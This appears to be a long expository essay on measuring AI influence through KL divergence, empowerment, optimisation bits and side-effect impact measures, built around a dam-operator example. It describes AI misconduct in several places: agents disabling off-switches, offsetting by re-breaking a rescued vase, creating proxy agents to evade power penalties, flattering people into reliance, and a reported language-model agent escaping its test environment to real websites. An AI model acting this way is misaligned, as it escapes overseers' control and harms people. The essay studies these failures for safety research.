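*Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence* (2012) credits the result to Gallager and Ryabko, and the geometrical reading to Csiszár. The proof has two halves. For any choice of p(a), with P̄ as the resulting average outcome distribution,

Σ p(a) KL(Pₐ ‖ Q) = I(A; S) + KL(P̄ ‖ Q).

The left side is an average of the distances from Q, so it cannot exceed the largest of them. The right side is at least I(A; S). The radius around any centre is therefore at least as large as any mutual information the agent can create, so it is at least the capacity.

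Let p(a) be the action distribution that achieves the capacity, and let Q be its average outcome distribution. If some action's outcomes lay further from Q than the capacity, taking that action slightly more often would raise the mutual information. The mutual information is already at its maximum, so no such action exists, and the radius of this ball equals the capacity.

In the unreliable gate example, the capacity-achieving operator tries to open the gate in two steps out of five and succeeds in half of those attempts, so the central distribution has a flood with probability 1/5. Trying to open the gate leads to a flood with probability 1/2, and leaving it alone never does. Both of these outcome distributions are 0.32 bits from the central one. A second lever that caused a flood one time in five would match the central distribution exactly and add nothing to the operator's empowerment.

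If a policy chooses among actions at random, its outcome distribution is a mixture of the actions' outcome distributions. KL divergence from a fixed centre is convex, so a mixture is never further from the centre than its furthest component. The ball therefore also contains the outcome distribution of every policy. For policies that react to observations over several steps, this holds only if the channel's inputs include reactive plans as well as fixed action sequences.

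*The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine, 2021) proves a version for whole policies. It studies algorithms that teach an agent varied skills before it has a task. Each skill is a policy, and the algorithms maximise the mutual information between the choice of skill and the states that the agent visits. The paper represents a policy's outcome by its occupancy measure, the share of discounted time that the policy spends in each state. The maximum mutual information equals the largest KL divergence from a central occupancy measure to any that the agent can achieve, when the central measure is chosen to make that largest divergence as small as possible.

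They also showed why the centre is a good starting point when the goal is not yet known. Suppose an adversary picks the reward after the agent has settled on a starting distribution, and the agent's loss is the reward it misses plus its KL divergence from that distribution. Starting from the central distribution minimises the worst-case loss, and that minimum is again the capacity. The skills need not include the best policy for every reward, because maximising mutual information selects only policies as far as possible from the average, and a policy nearer the centre may be the best one for some task.

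Low empowerment therefore limits how far any policy's outcomes can diverge from a centre, even if the policy has a hidden objective. But nobody chose that centre as a model of good conduct. When the gate works, the centre is an operator who opens it half the time. A policy that is certain to cause a flood is one bit from that centre, but it is 19.9 bits from the reference operator, who opens the gate at any given step with probability one in a million, and infinitely far from the cautious operator.

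A weaker guarantee holds for any demonstrator. Pinsker's inequality, which *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence* also covers, limits how much two distributions can differ in the probability of any event, based on their KL divergence. Applying it between each of two policies and the centre shows that the policies can differ by at most √(2C) in the probability of any outcome, where C is the empowerment in nats. If the gate works one time in 100, C is about 0.0037 and the limit is about 0.086, though the true difference is at most 0.01. Locking down the controls therefore protects against every policy, but a one per cent chance of a flood may still be far too high.

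### The proposal to penalise influence

Researchers have often used empowerment as a reward in its own right. Agents that maximise it tend to avoid walls and pick up keys. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) considered penalising it instead. They would rather a cleaning robot kept its bucket of water well away from delicate electronics, even if it had no plan to mop near them. A penalty on empowerment would discourage the robot from bringing the water near the electronics.

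Amodei and colleagues added that the idea "would not quite work", because empowerment measures precision of control more than total impact. An agent that can choose whether to press a button that cuts electrical power to a million houses gets at most one bit of empowerment from the button, because the choice contains only one bit. Conversely, if someone nearby writes down everything the agent does, the agent has maximum empowerment even if its impact is low.

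Both problems appear at the dam if the outcome includes the whole record of 1,000 replies and whether the valley floods. The operator can produce 2¹⁰⁰⁰ sequences of replies, each with or without a flood, so its empowerment is 1,001 bits. Locking the gate removes one bit, while fixing the style of two replies in advance removes two. A penalty on empowerment would therefore reward the operator more for giving up those two choices than for giving up the ability to flood the valley.

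Leaving the replies out of the sensor would fix this, but someone would have to know beforehand that floods matter and replies do not. Empowerment would still not reflect the million houses, because a single yes-or-no outcome counts for at most one bit however many people it affects. Bits of optimisation leave out the stakes in the same way.

Amodei and colleagues also objected that an agent under such a penalty might destroy a vase to lose the option of breaking it later. An operator could likewise flood the valley at the first step. If the flood is irreversible, the operator has zero empowerment over the valley for the rest of the run, so a penalty on empowerment can reward it for causing the flood.

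Despite these objections, Amodei and colleagues thought empowerment showed how much of the general idea of influence a simple measure could capture, and suggested looking for better variants. Some later work has moved from channel capacity towards goals. The dissertation *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) proposes a measure of power that its author considers better than empowerment. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), which aims to increase human power through AI systems, replaces capacity with the ability to attain a wide range of possible goals. This is closer to the ordinary meaning of power, but it does not obviously solve the problem of the million houses, because a blackout is still only one condition among many unless someone gives it more weight.

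### Estimates for language-model agents

In *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2026) tried to measure something similar for language models that browse websites, play text games and use software tools. They hoped this measure would indicate general ability without the work of designing and scoring tasks.

Effective empowerment drops the maximum from the definition of empowerment. At each state the agent visits, it is the mutual information between the agent's next action and the state a random number of steps later, with nearer states more likely. Averaging over the visited states gives one number for the agent in that environment. Effective empowerment therefore depends on the agent's policy as well as its situation, and it can fall well below the channel capacity if the agent uses its options badly.

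The quantity is hard to estimate by counting when observations are text, because two sentences may describe the same state in different words. Song and colleagues first used a pretrained language model to turn observations and actions into short lists of numbers. They then trained a network to pick out the true later observation from a batch that also contained observations from other runs. The network did this once with only the current observation and once with the agent's action as well. If the action makes the true later observation easier to pick out, it carries information about that observation. The estimate is the average difference between the network's scores with and without the action.

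They tested the new method in two games where they could calculate the true values directly: a small grid with boxes in the agent's way, and the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle of stacked disks. The rank correlation between estimated and true values was 0.80 to 0.94, where 1 means that both rank the states in the same order. When a language model reworded the observations, direct counting had a typical error of 0.30 bits in the grid and 0.44 in the puzzle, compared with 0.05 and 0.13 for the new method.

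In both games, agents with higher effective empowerment also tended to earn more reward. Removing the instruction to reason step by step before acting cut effective empowerment from 0.19 to 0.01 bits in the grid and from 0.29 to 0.09 in the puzzle. The results in more realistic settings were mixed:

| Setting | Agents | Relation between effective empowerment and reward |
|---|---|---|
| WebArena (web browsing): GitLab, Reddit and shop administration | Four models | Rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.94 |
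| WebArena: shopping | The same four | Roughly flat |
| WebArena: all four domains together | 16 pairs of model and domain | Rank correlation of 0.39 |
| τ-bench (customer service): airline | Three sizes of Qwen2.5 | Same order as reward |
| τ-bench: retail | The same three | Reversed |
| τ-bench: both domains together | Six pairs of model and domain | Rank correlation of 0.71 |

The high correlations within single domains come from very few models, and the pooled WebArena correlation is modest. It was still higher than those for the alternatives Song and colleagues tried, such as the variety of states an agent visits, none of which exceeded 0.16. They suspect that reasoning about prices limited the agents more than navigation did in the shopping tasks. In the retail tasks, every model passed only 3–7% of the time, and the smaller ones invented many kinds of invalid tool calls. Each kind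 produced a different error message, which the measure counted as influence over what happened next.

Another failure is more relevant to safety. Qwen2.5-32B did badly at the Reddit tasks but had fairly high effective empowerment. In about 40% of its runs, it left the test's copy of Reddit and went to outside websites, including the real Reddit. Song and colleagues say that this artificially inflated the estimate. The estimate was misleading as a measure of task ability, but an agent that leaves its test environment can affect more of the world, so a measure of influence should go up when this happens.

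Another experiment tested whether the measure could detect an agent gaining access. In a version of the shop administration tasks without automatic login, the agent had to find a username and password on another page and type them in. GPT-4o, with a memory of one previous step, succeeded in 137 of 182 runs. Typing valid credentials scored 0.27 bits on average, compared with −0.09 for invalid ones. The estimate can be negative, although true mutual information cannot. The difference was clear for passwords but not statistically significant for usernames. The method thus identified an important action that no one had specified in advance.

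However, the score for logging in depended on the agent sometimes doing something else. If an agent always typed the correct password when it reached that page, an observer would learn nothing new about the future from the action, and the agent's exact effective empowerment there would be zero. The varied tasks in these experiments gave the agents reasons to act differently from run to run. A model that ignored its instructions and pursued one fixed goal by the same route every time would have no effective empowerment, even if it always reached the goal.

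## Impact measures and the choice of baseline

Unlike empowerment, which compares an agent's options with one another, an impact measure compares what the agent does to the world with what would have happened otherwise. Researchers developed such measures to keep AI systems from causing side effects, which are changes that the designer did not want but forgot to forbid. For example, a robot rewarded for carrying a box across a room has no reason to walk around a vase unless the designer accounted for the vase in the reward.

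Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, split an impact measure into two parts that a designer can choose separately. The baseline is the course of events to compare with, and the deviation measure is a rule for how far the actual state of the world lies from the baseline state. At each step, the agent receives

r(sₜ, aₜ) − β · d(sₜ₊₁; s′ₜ₊₁),

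where r is the reward for the task, s is the actual state, s′ is the baseline state at the same time, d is the deviation, and β sets the price of a deviation. With a suitable β, the penalty is large enough to make the robot walk around the vase, but not so large that a cooking robot gives up on an omelette to save the eggs. The KL penalty in language-model training has the same form, with the base model's behaviour as the baseline and KL divergence as the deviation measure.

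### Three baselines

The *starting-state baseline* is the state of the world when the agent began. Measuring deviation from it penalises natural change. In one of Krakovna and colleagues' gridworlds (small simulated worlds made of squares), a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry customer, who eats it. The agent can reach its goal equally fast whether or not it takes the dish off the belt. But eating the sushi permanently changes the world from its starting state, so the penalty gives the agent a reason to take away the customer's food. On a scale from 0 (the undesired behaviour) to 1 (the best behaviour), agents with two of the deviation measures described below scored 0, while an agent with no penalty scored 0.8.

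The *inaction baseline* is the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing since the start. The customer eats the sushi in that world too, so the agent has no reason to interfere. But this baseline can give the agent a reason to undo its own useful effects. Suppose a vase is about to fall off the end of the belt, and the agent earns a reward for taking it off. The vase breaks in the baseline, so the agent is penalised while the real vase stays intact. It can avoid further penalties by collecting the reward and then putting the vase back on the belt to break. With several versions of the penalty, the agent did this, which is called offsetting, and scored 0, compared with 0.98 for an agent with no penalty.

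*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced the *stepwise-inaction baseline*, the state that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing instead of its latest action. Once the agent has rescued the vase, doing nothing leaves the vase safe, so putting it back counts as a new deviation. This baseline misses delayed effects. If the agent drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is still whole one step later. By the time it hits the ground, it would break even if the agent did nothing at that step, so the measure never penalizes the agent for breaking it.

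The usual fix is an inaction rollout, which simulates what follows if the agent does nothing from now on. The designer runs one rollout from the actual state and one from the baseline state, then compares the two futures. The vase breaks only in the rollout from the actual state, so the agent is penalized when it lets go of the vase.

Even with rollouts, an agent may have no incentive to prevent a harmful effect it has already set in motion. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an agent that has to open the front door to go to a shop, when wind through the open door will knock over a vase. The agent is penalized for the broken vase when it opens the door, whether or not it closes the door afterwards. The default future then includes the broken vase, so the agent has no reason to go back and close the door. *Tradeoff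 between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (Krakovna, writing as Vika, 2020) gives a similar example, in which a car is penalized for running over a pedestrian when it accelerates towards a red light and then has no incentive to brake.

Closing the door and braking are also forms of offsetting, but desirable ones. In *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) explain that offsetting is undesirable when it undoes the goal of the task, such as keeping the vase on the belt from breaking, and desirable when it undoes something that was only a means to the goal, such as opening the door to get to the shop. The inaction baseline encourages both kinds of offsetting, and the stepwise baseline encourages neither.

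Vika preferred to solve this by keeping the inaction baseline and changing the task reward. If the agent receives reward in every state where the vase is intact, it loses reward by putting the vase back where it would break. Lindner and colleagues object that an agent that keeps receiving reward after finishing its task has a reason to resist being switched off, and that many tasks have no distinct completed state.

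### Measuring the deviation

The simplest deviation measure asks how hard it is to get back to the baseline state. Define the reachability of state y from state x as

R(x; y) = max E[γᴺ],

where N is the number of steps it takes to get from x to y, the maximum is over the agent's policies, and γ is a discount factor of at most 1. Reachability is 1 if the agent is already there and 0 if it can never get there. With γ = 0.99, a state ten steps away has a reachability of about 0.90. *Unreachability* is then

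d(s; s′) = 1 − R(s; s′).

Every irreversible change gets the maximum penalty of 1, so the agent receives the same penalty for breaking one vase as for breaking a hundred. In a gridworld where a box blocks the way to the goal, the fastest route pushes the box into a corner, where it stays forever. A slightly longer route leaves the box movable, but the agent still cannot restore the exact starting position. Both routes receive a penalty of 1, so the agent took the faster one and scored 0 with all three baselines.

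*Relative reachability*, which Krakovna and colleagues proposed in 2018, averages the loss of reachability over all the states in the set S of possible states:

d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) Σ max( R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0 ),

where the sum runs over every state x. A box in a corner puts more states out of reach than a box that can still move, so the penalty now favours the longer route. Agents with this measure scored close to 1 with every baseline.

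The penalty grows less than proportionally with the damage. Suppose a room contains 100 vases, each either intact or permanently broken, and ignore discounting. Breaking one vase makes half of the 2¹⁰⁰ possible arrangements unreachable, so the penalty is 0.5. If all 100 are broken, only one arrangement is reachable and the penalty is just below 1, so the other 99 vases together add slightly less to the penalty than the first.

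*Attainable utility* replaces states with goals. The designer chooses a set 𝓡 of auxiliary reward functions and calculates how much the agent's ability to earn each of them has changed:

d(s; s′) = (1/|𝓡|) Σ |Vᵣ(s′) − Vᵣ(s)|,

where Vᵣ(s) is the most reward of type r that the agent could expect to earn from state s onwards. Turner and colleagues' version compares an action a with doing nothing, written ∅, and divides by the agent's total ability so that the units of reward do not matter:

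penalty = Σ |Qᵣ(s, a) − Qᵣ(s, ∅)| / Σ Qᵣ(s, ∅),

where Qᵣ(s, a) is the most reward of type r that the agent could expect after taking action a in state s.

This measure penalises gains in ability as well as losses. An agent that avoids being switched off keeps abilities it would otherwise have lost, and a penalty on losses alone would not penalise it for doing so.

Turner and colleagues tested the measure in five gridworlds. The agent was supposed to avoid wedging a crate in a corner, bumping into a person, disabling its off-switch, putting a rescued vase back on a belt, and blocking a pallet on its way to a person. The auxiliary rewards were 30 random functions that contained no information about these outcomes.

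| Deviation measure | Baseline | Changes that count | Tests failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | None | Crate, person, off-switch |
| Attainable utility | Stepwise inaction | Gains and losses | None |
| Attainable utility | Inaction | Gains and losses | Vase |
| Attainable utility | Starting state | Gains and losses | Off-switch, pallet |
| Attainable utility | Stepwise inaction | Losses only | Off-switch |
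| Relative reachability | Inaction | Losses only | Off-switch, vase |

Turner and colleagues expected relative reachability to pass all five tests if it used the stepwise baseline and counted gains, so the table is better evidence about those two choices than about whether to measure states or goals. They found that as few as five random reward functions were enough to prevent the side effect with the crate, and concluded that an agent's abilities to pursue different goals tend to rise and fall together.

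The agents in the table used inaction rollouts. Another version that learned without a model of its world and compared only a single step failed the off-switch test. To see why, suppose the only auxiliary goal is to stay switched on, with one unit of reward per step and γ = 0.996. Staying on forever is worth 250. But an agent that does nothing now can still disable the switch at the next step, so disabling it now appears to gain only 1.

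### What counts as a large change

Unlike KL divergence, relative reachability and attainable utility depend on whether an outcome destroys possibilities. They can penalize a flood but not an equally rare cough, because only the flood does so.

The drawback is that the penalty depends on how someone describes the world. Suppose a flood is permanent, and we describe the dam example by whether the valley is dry or flooded and by one entry in a permanent log, which is blank, A or B. A flood puts three of the six possible states out of reach, for a relative reachability penalty of 1/2. Answering a message in style A puts four out of reach, for a larger penalty of 2/3. Krakovna and colleagues suggested giving each state a weight learned from human feedback, which would fix this example but requires somebody to say what matters.

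KL divergence on a fixed set of outcomes needs no weights, because the formula uses only the outcomes' probabilities. Somebody still has to choose the set, but the divergence on any set is at most the lifetime divergence.

Attainable utility similarly depends on the choice of goals, and it measures only the agent's own abilities. Turner remarked in the discussion of Vika's post that a vase broken on the other side of the planet would never affect the calculation. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, review a related loophole in which an agent penalized for gaining power can create a second agent to hold the power, since the second agent's abilities do not count toward the penalty.

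Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, wanted an impact measure that would work even for a very powerful AI with a carelessly chosen goal. Their AI maximises u − μR, where u is a bounded reward for the task, R is the impact and μ is the weight on the impact penalty. The baseline is a world in which the AI was never turned on. To make that world possible, they imagined sending the start signal through an unstable gas that has a tiny chance of blocking it.

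One of their definitions of R describes the world by a very long list of varied facts, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. Each combination of values is a cell, and R is the largest change in any cell's probability caused by switching on the AI. They hope that nobody could take over the world without changing something on the list.

This formula also depends on what the description lists. Suppose the baseline is the reference operator at the dam, and the list contains the style of all 1,000 replies and whether the valley floods. The stylist puts almost all its probability in one cell (every reply in style A, valley dry), so R is about 0.999. The saboteur spreads its floods over 2¹⁰⁰⁰ sequences of replies, so no cell changes by more than 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. If the list contains only the flood, the stylist scores 0 and the saboteur 0.999. Armstrong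 and Levinstein mention softer versions of the formula, and adding up the differences over all the cells would at least register the saboteur.

We can't tell which changes are large from a purely physical description. Naiff and Goel repeat Armstrong's example of an AI whose actions slightly shift the Earth, which noticeably changes the planets' orbits over a billion years. Measured by displaced mass, killing everyone on Earth would be trivial by comparison. Lindner and colleagues imagine a chemical plant that is penalized for each kilogram of waste. The plant may use a reaction that produces a little toxic waste rather than one that produces a lot of oxygen.

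Chaos is another difficulty, because almost anything an agent does will eventually change the weather, so comparing two particular futures makes every action look enormous. Armstrong and Levinstein therefore compare probabilities, as KL divergence does. If a voter's choice of breakfast happens to swing an election, but nobody could have predicted which way, the probabilities hardly change. Lindner and colleagues also recommended measuring a divergence between the distributions of outcomes under the agent and under the baseline, but in 2021 they knew of no method that did so.

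Finally, someone has to decide how much weight to give the impact penalty. The obvious procedure is to start with a weight so high that the AI does nothing, then lower it until the AI does something useful. Armstrong and Levinstein warn that the AI may stay inactive through a million small reductions and then become dangerous at the next one. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, list three limits of Turner's method: it has no principled way to set the weight, it requires calculating the best attainable reward for every auxiliary goal, and it offers no guarantees about how often harm occurs. For language-model agents, they kept the form of the penalty but replaced the attainable rewards with scores from other models and simple checks.

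### A demonstrator as the baseline

All these baselines are based on doing nothing or leaving things as they were. For a policy that imitates a person, the natural baseline is instead what that person would have done.

Armstrong and Levinstein came close to measuring impact against a reference policy when they considered an AI that sends messages. Compared with silence, any coherent message is a large change. They suggested adding a stand-in, such as a person or a chatbot, that writes a message if the AI stays off. A low-impact AI would then have reason to imitate the stand-in perfectly and do nothing more.

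One proposal for getting better advice than the stand-in's is to compare only worlds in which the advice turned out well. Suppose that the stand-in picks one of 1,000 stocks at random, and that a good outcome means the chosen stock beats all the others. The AI should then act as the stand-in does in the one case in a thousand where it picks the best stock. This conditions the reference on an event of probability 0.001, which gives a KL divergence of about ten bits from the original reference. The saboteur also conditions the reference, but on a flood, so the method's safety depends on which event is chosen.

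A policy can match its demonstrator exactly and still be very different from doing nothing. An exact imitation of a central banker raises interest rates in the same circumstances and with the same probabilities as the banker, so its divergence from the banker is zero, but millions of people pay more for their mortgages. Similarly, an exact imitation of a general could start a war with zero divergence from the general.

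At a second dam, the reservoir overflows in half of all storms if nobody acts, and a skilled operator lowers the risk to 1%. An exact copy of the operator would therefore prevent 49 floods in every 100 storms. If the only outcomes are "flood" and "no flood", the copy's divergence from inaction is 0.92 bits. With the operator as the reference, the copy's divergence is zero and that of a machine that does nothing is 2.3 bits, so the idle machine counts as more influential than the copy.

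If the comparison also covers actions, the copy's divergence from inaction is infinite, because an idle machine never touches the gate. Armstrong and Levinstein ran into the same problem and ruled out KL divergence as a measure of impact, because the AI is certain to be on in one of their two worlds and cannot be on in the other.

The case for using inaction as the baseline is that it reveals a powerful demonstrator's influence without requiring anyone to vouch for the demonstrator's conduct. Krakovna and colleagues (2020) stress that a baseline represents what happens by default, which need not be safe or good. If doing nothing leads to a bad outcome, the agent did not cause it.

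Lindner and colleagues disagree, and argue that a baseline should be safe. Doing nothing can be unsafe. For example, a car that does nothing on a motorway crashes. With the stepwise baseline, an unsafe baseline action can also hide smaller harms. Krakovna and colleagues noted in 2018 that on a winding road the default outcome at any moment is a crash, so the agent is not penalized for spilling coffee in the car.

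Doing nothing is also often hard to define. For an AI in charge of a dam, it could mean sending no commands, holding the gate in its current position, or never having been installed. These have different effects if the gate opens by itself when it receives no signal. Even a world in which the AI fails to start is complicated, because the engineers would probably try again, as Armstrong and Levinstein point out.

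Using a demonstrator as the baseline avoids several of these problems. Many jobs have records of what a person did, even though nobody can say what inaction would be. A careful driver follows the road, brakes at red lights and closes the door on the way out, so a policy that does the same incurs no penalty for useful work or for desirable offsetting. In the discussion of Vika's post, Turner similarly suggested training a "dumber" policy to represent what should normally happen and using it in place of inaction.

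When an AI replaces one person, the demonstrator and inaction baselines may be nearly the same, because the person would have kept doing the job if the AI had never been turned on. The baselines differ when the AI does work that nobody would otherwise have done. For example, a thousand copies of a general, each with its own army, all have zero divergence from the general. Armstrong and Levinstein had a similar worry, that many AIs with a low impact individually could have a large impact together.

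A small divergence from a demonstrator therefore limits only how far the policy's influence differs from the demonstrator's. By Pinsker's inequality, two policies with a divergence of D nats differ by at most √(D/2) in the probability of any outcome. If an AI at the second dam stays within 0.02 nats of the skilled operator, its flood risk differs from the operator's by at most 10 percentage points, so it is at most 11%. Compared with inaction, the AI still prevents at least 39 floods in every 100 storms.

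## Cases that the four measures rank differently

The same policy can score high on one of the four measures (KL divergence, bits of optimisation, empowerment and impact) and low on another. To compare them, we need a unit for impact. Suppose the valley below the dam has 1,000 houses and any flood destroys them all. We measure impact as the expected number of houses destroyed, minus the number that would be destroyed if nobody ever touched the gate. The reference operator floods the valley in one run out of 1,000, so its impact is one house.

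### Six policies

The stylist always answers in style A, and the saboteur is the reference operator conditioned on a flood. Four more policies join them here.

The *floodway copy* operates the gate at another dam, where opening it diverts high water away from a city and into a valley of 1,000 houses. The human operator there opens the gate as a routine part of the job, with probability ½ at each of 1,000 steps. The copy imitates the operator exactly, and its reference policy is the operator's policy.

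The *twin* runs the same program as the reference operator but with a different random seed. On average, its style differs from the reference operator's on 500 of the 1,000 messages. In a chaotic world, those differences eventually change the weather, and with it nearly every later detail of history. But the twin doesn't make any kind of history more probable than the reference operator does.

The *guard* is the cautious operator, who never opens the gate but has a key to the gate room and could flood the valley at any step.

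The *diarist* is a language model conditioned on one arbitrary pattern of rainy and sunny days. It simulates the dam by writing its log, which records the operator's actions and the weather on each of 30 days. Without the conditioning, the model makes rain and sun equally likely each day, and its simulated operator acts like the reference operator whatever the weather. The example comes from an online discussion about having language models imitate human researchers, where a commenter used it to show that a model can describe a very improbable world without doing much optimisation.

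| Policy | Lifetime divergence | Average score if floods are preferred | Empowerment over the valley | Impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stylist | 1,000 bits | 0.01 bits | 1 bit | 1 house |
| Saboteur | 10 bits | 10 bits | 1 bit | 1,000 houses |
| Floodway copy | 0 bits | 0 bits | 1 bit | 1,000 houses |
| Twin | 0 bits | 0.01 bits | 1 bit | 1 house |
| Guard | 0.0014 bits | 0 bits | 1 bit | 0 houses |
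| Diarist | 30 bits | 0.01 bits | 1 bit | 1 simulated house |

The floodway copy and the twin have the same action probabilities as their references, so their divergence is zero. The guard's divergence is the same as the cautious operator's, 0.001 nats, converted to bits. The diarist's pattern has probability 2⁻³⁰, which gives 30 bits. At the floodway, a flood scores almost zero because the human operator floods that valley in all but one of every 2¹⁰⁰⁰ runs.

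The floodway copy ranks last by divergence but ties for first by impact. The stylist has by far the largest divergence, but its impact is the same as the reference operator's. Empowerment doesn't separate the policies, since all six operators have a working gate (the diarist's is simulated). Locking the gate room would reduce every operator's empowerment to zero.

### Three cases where the measure depends on the question

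The twin's impact is one house because we measure impact by comparing expected losses. If we instead compared the twin's run with the reference operator's run on the same day, exactly one of them would have a flood in about 2 of every 1,000 comparisons. The twin would have caused half of those floods and prevented the other half. Comparing single runs would therefore show a great deal of change, but no steering toward or away from floods.

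Empowerment can also be misleading in a chaotic world. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* quotes the rule that, in a deterministic world, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of sensor states that the agent's actions can reach. The operator has four possible actions at each of 1,000 steps. If every sequence leads to a different future and the sensor registers every detail, the operator has 2,000 bits of empowerment, despite not knowing which sequence brings rain. Subjective empowerment uses the effects the agent expects, so it doesn't count differences between futures that the operator can't predict.

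For the diarist, the number of bits of optimisation depends on whose preferences we use. It is 30 bits if we use the preferences of someone who wanted exactly that pattern of weather. Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power* raises this problem by asking how one could tell that a random-looking string of 30 coin flips was not what some mind had wanted. His answer is that a claim about what a mind wants and how powerful it is should shorten the total description of events. Naming an arbitrary pattern of 30 days takes 30 bits, as many as the claim could remove, so the description gets no shorter. Naming "a flood" takes far fewer bits than describing all the actions that might lead to one, so a run of floods can justify the claim.

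The same discussion of language models shows how 30 bits of weather could matter a lot. Rain on the right days in the right districts might keep enough voters at home to change who wins an election, and so which laws pass. Each day would look ordinary, and the divergence would be the same as for an equally probable but meaningless pattern. An operator of a real dam who produced a chosen pattern of weather would have astonishing control over the atmosphere, whereas the diarist only has to write "rain" or "sun".

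### Whether the guard has influence

The guard is the hardest case to settle, because people disagree about whether an unused ability counts as influence. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) describes two agents locked in separate rooms, one of whom has a key. The agent with the key has more empowerment even if it never leaves.

Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, takes a similar view of an AI that can only give advice, which a person follows some fraction of the time. He defines the person's power as the value they can guarantee for themselves whatever the AI says, so the worst messages it could send count, "exercised or not". He connects this to the philosopher Philip Pettit's idea of freedom as non-domination, which holds that a person who lives at the mercy of a kind master is still unfree. The residents of the valley similarly depend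 on the guard's goodwill.

The objection is that this makes almost everyone powerful. Any bus driver could steer into a river, but nobody would call drivers influential for that if they never do it. The objection seems right if the question is what a policy will do, since the probability of a flood under the guard's policy is zero. But the ability to cause a flood matters if the policy might change or if nobody is sure what it is.

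In Oberman's model, an adviser's ability to influence people can also grow without any visible effect on their behaviour. The adviser can flatter people into relying on it while recommending only what they would have done anyway. Comparing their actions with and without its message shows no difference at that step, however strict the threshold, but the adviser can steer more of what they do later.

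### Which small values carry over

There are twelve ordered pairs of measures. In two of them, a small value of one guarantees a small value of the other.

| If this is small | Is this small too? | Reason or counterexample |
|---|---|---|
| Divergence | Score: yes | The limit on the average score holds for every ranking |
| Divergence | Empowerment: no | Guard: 0.0014 bits of divergence, 1 bit of empowerment |
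| Divergence | Impact: no | Floodway copy: 0 bits, 1,000 houses |
| Score | Divergence: no | Stylist: 0.01 bits if floods are preferred, 1,000 bits of divergence |
| Score | Empowerment: no | Guard: 0 bits if floods are preferred, 1 bit of empowerment |
| Score | Impact: no | Floodway copy: 0 bits if floods are preferred, 1,000 houses |
| Empowerment | Divergence: no | Stylist with the gate room locked: 0 bits over the valley, 1,000 bits of divergence |
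| Empowerment | Score: no | An unreliable gate that the reference never tries |
| Empowerment | Impact: yes, for fixed stakes | Policies differ in the probability of any outcome by at most √(2C) |
| Impact | Divergence: no | Stylist: 1 house, 1,000 bits |
| Impact | Score: no | Guard moved to the floodway: 0 houses, 1,000 bits if a dry valley is preferred |
| Impact | Empowerment: no | Guard: 0 houses, 1 bit |

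Even a policy with zero divergence can average a score of up to 1.44 bits by luck, so a "small" score has to allow for that. With a divergence of 0.020 bits, the gambler could average at most about 1.7 bits under any ranking.

The unreliable gate allows one attempt per run and works one time in 100, so empowerment over the valley is about 0.005 bits. An operator who always tries it floods the valley in 1% of runs. If the reference is the guard, who never tries it, a flood has probability zero under the reference, so the score for a flood and the average score are both infinite. The two measures can differ this much because low empowerment limits how often an operator can reach an outcome, without limiting how rare that outcome is under the reference.

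The link from empowerment to impact uses a standard inequality that Oberman also uses. A quantity's averages under two distributions differ by at most its range times the total variation distance between the distributions. For the unreliable gate, √(2C) is about 0.086, so the operator's impact is at most 86 houses, though the true maximum is ten. This bound holds only if the sensor registers the losses and doing nothing is one of the operator's options. If the valley had a million houses, the bound would be 86,000, so what counts as small empowerment depends on the stakes.

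Two of the failures disappear under stronger assumptions. A small score under one ranking says little about divergence, but a small average score under *every* ranking of trajectories does guarantee a small divergence. To see why, rank each trajectory τ by the ratio π(τ)/ρ(τ), with the highest ratio first. The average of this ratio under the reference is at most 1, so the reference can give a probability of at most 1/r to trajectories whose ratio is r or more. A trajectory with ratio r therefore scores at least log r. Averaging over the policy's runs gives

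average score under this ranking ≥ KL(π ‖ ρ).

Under this ranking, the stylist's most preferred trajectories have every answer in style A, which gives a score of 1,000 bits. Divergence is thus an upper bound on the score under any ranking, and for some ranking the score equals the divergence. KL divergence can therefore seem to overstate influence, because it accounts for the preferences of somebody who cares about answer style above everything else.

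The inference from divergence to impact can also be repaired. The floodway copy has a large impact only because its demonstrator does. If we measure losses relative to the demonstrator instead of inaction, Pinsker's inequality and the inequality above limit the extra loss to 1,000 × √(D/2) houses. For the gambler, this limit is 84 houses, and the actual extra loss is nine.

### What each measure knows about preferences

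The measures disagree largely because they use different amounts of information about what people want. Divergence and empowerment use none once someone has chosen which actions or outcomes to compare. Bits of optimisation require an order of preference over outcomes. Impact, at least when measured in houses, also requires a value for how much each outcome matters.

In an example from Yudkowsky, a switch determines whether the world is saved or destroyed. If nobody knows which way the switch is set, an operation that forces it into the right position removes one bit of uncertainty. By the second law of thermodynamics, the operation must put one bit of entropy somewhere else, such as into a photon of waste heat. Physically, the switch and the photon each account for one bit, but people care which way the switch is set.

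*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* works out what happens when a robot ignores this difference while trying to help a person. The person has one of four goals, and the robot decides which of two sets of controls will work. One set is a board of seven switches unrelated to any goal. The person can flip one switch or none at each of three steps, which gives 8³ distinguishable histories and 9 bits of empowerment. The other set lets the person reach any one of the four goals at any one of the three steps, or none at all, which gives 13 histories and 3.7 bits. A robot that maximises the person's empowerment therefore chooses the switches, which leave every goal out of reach.

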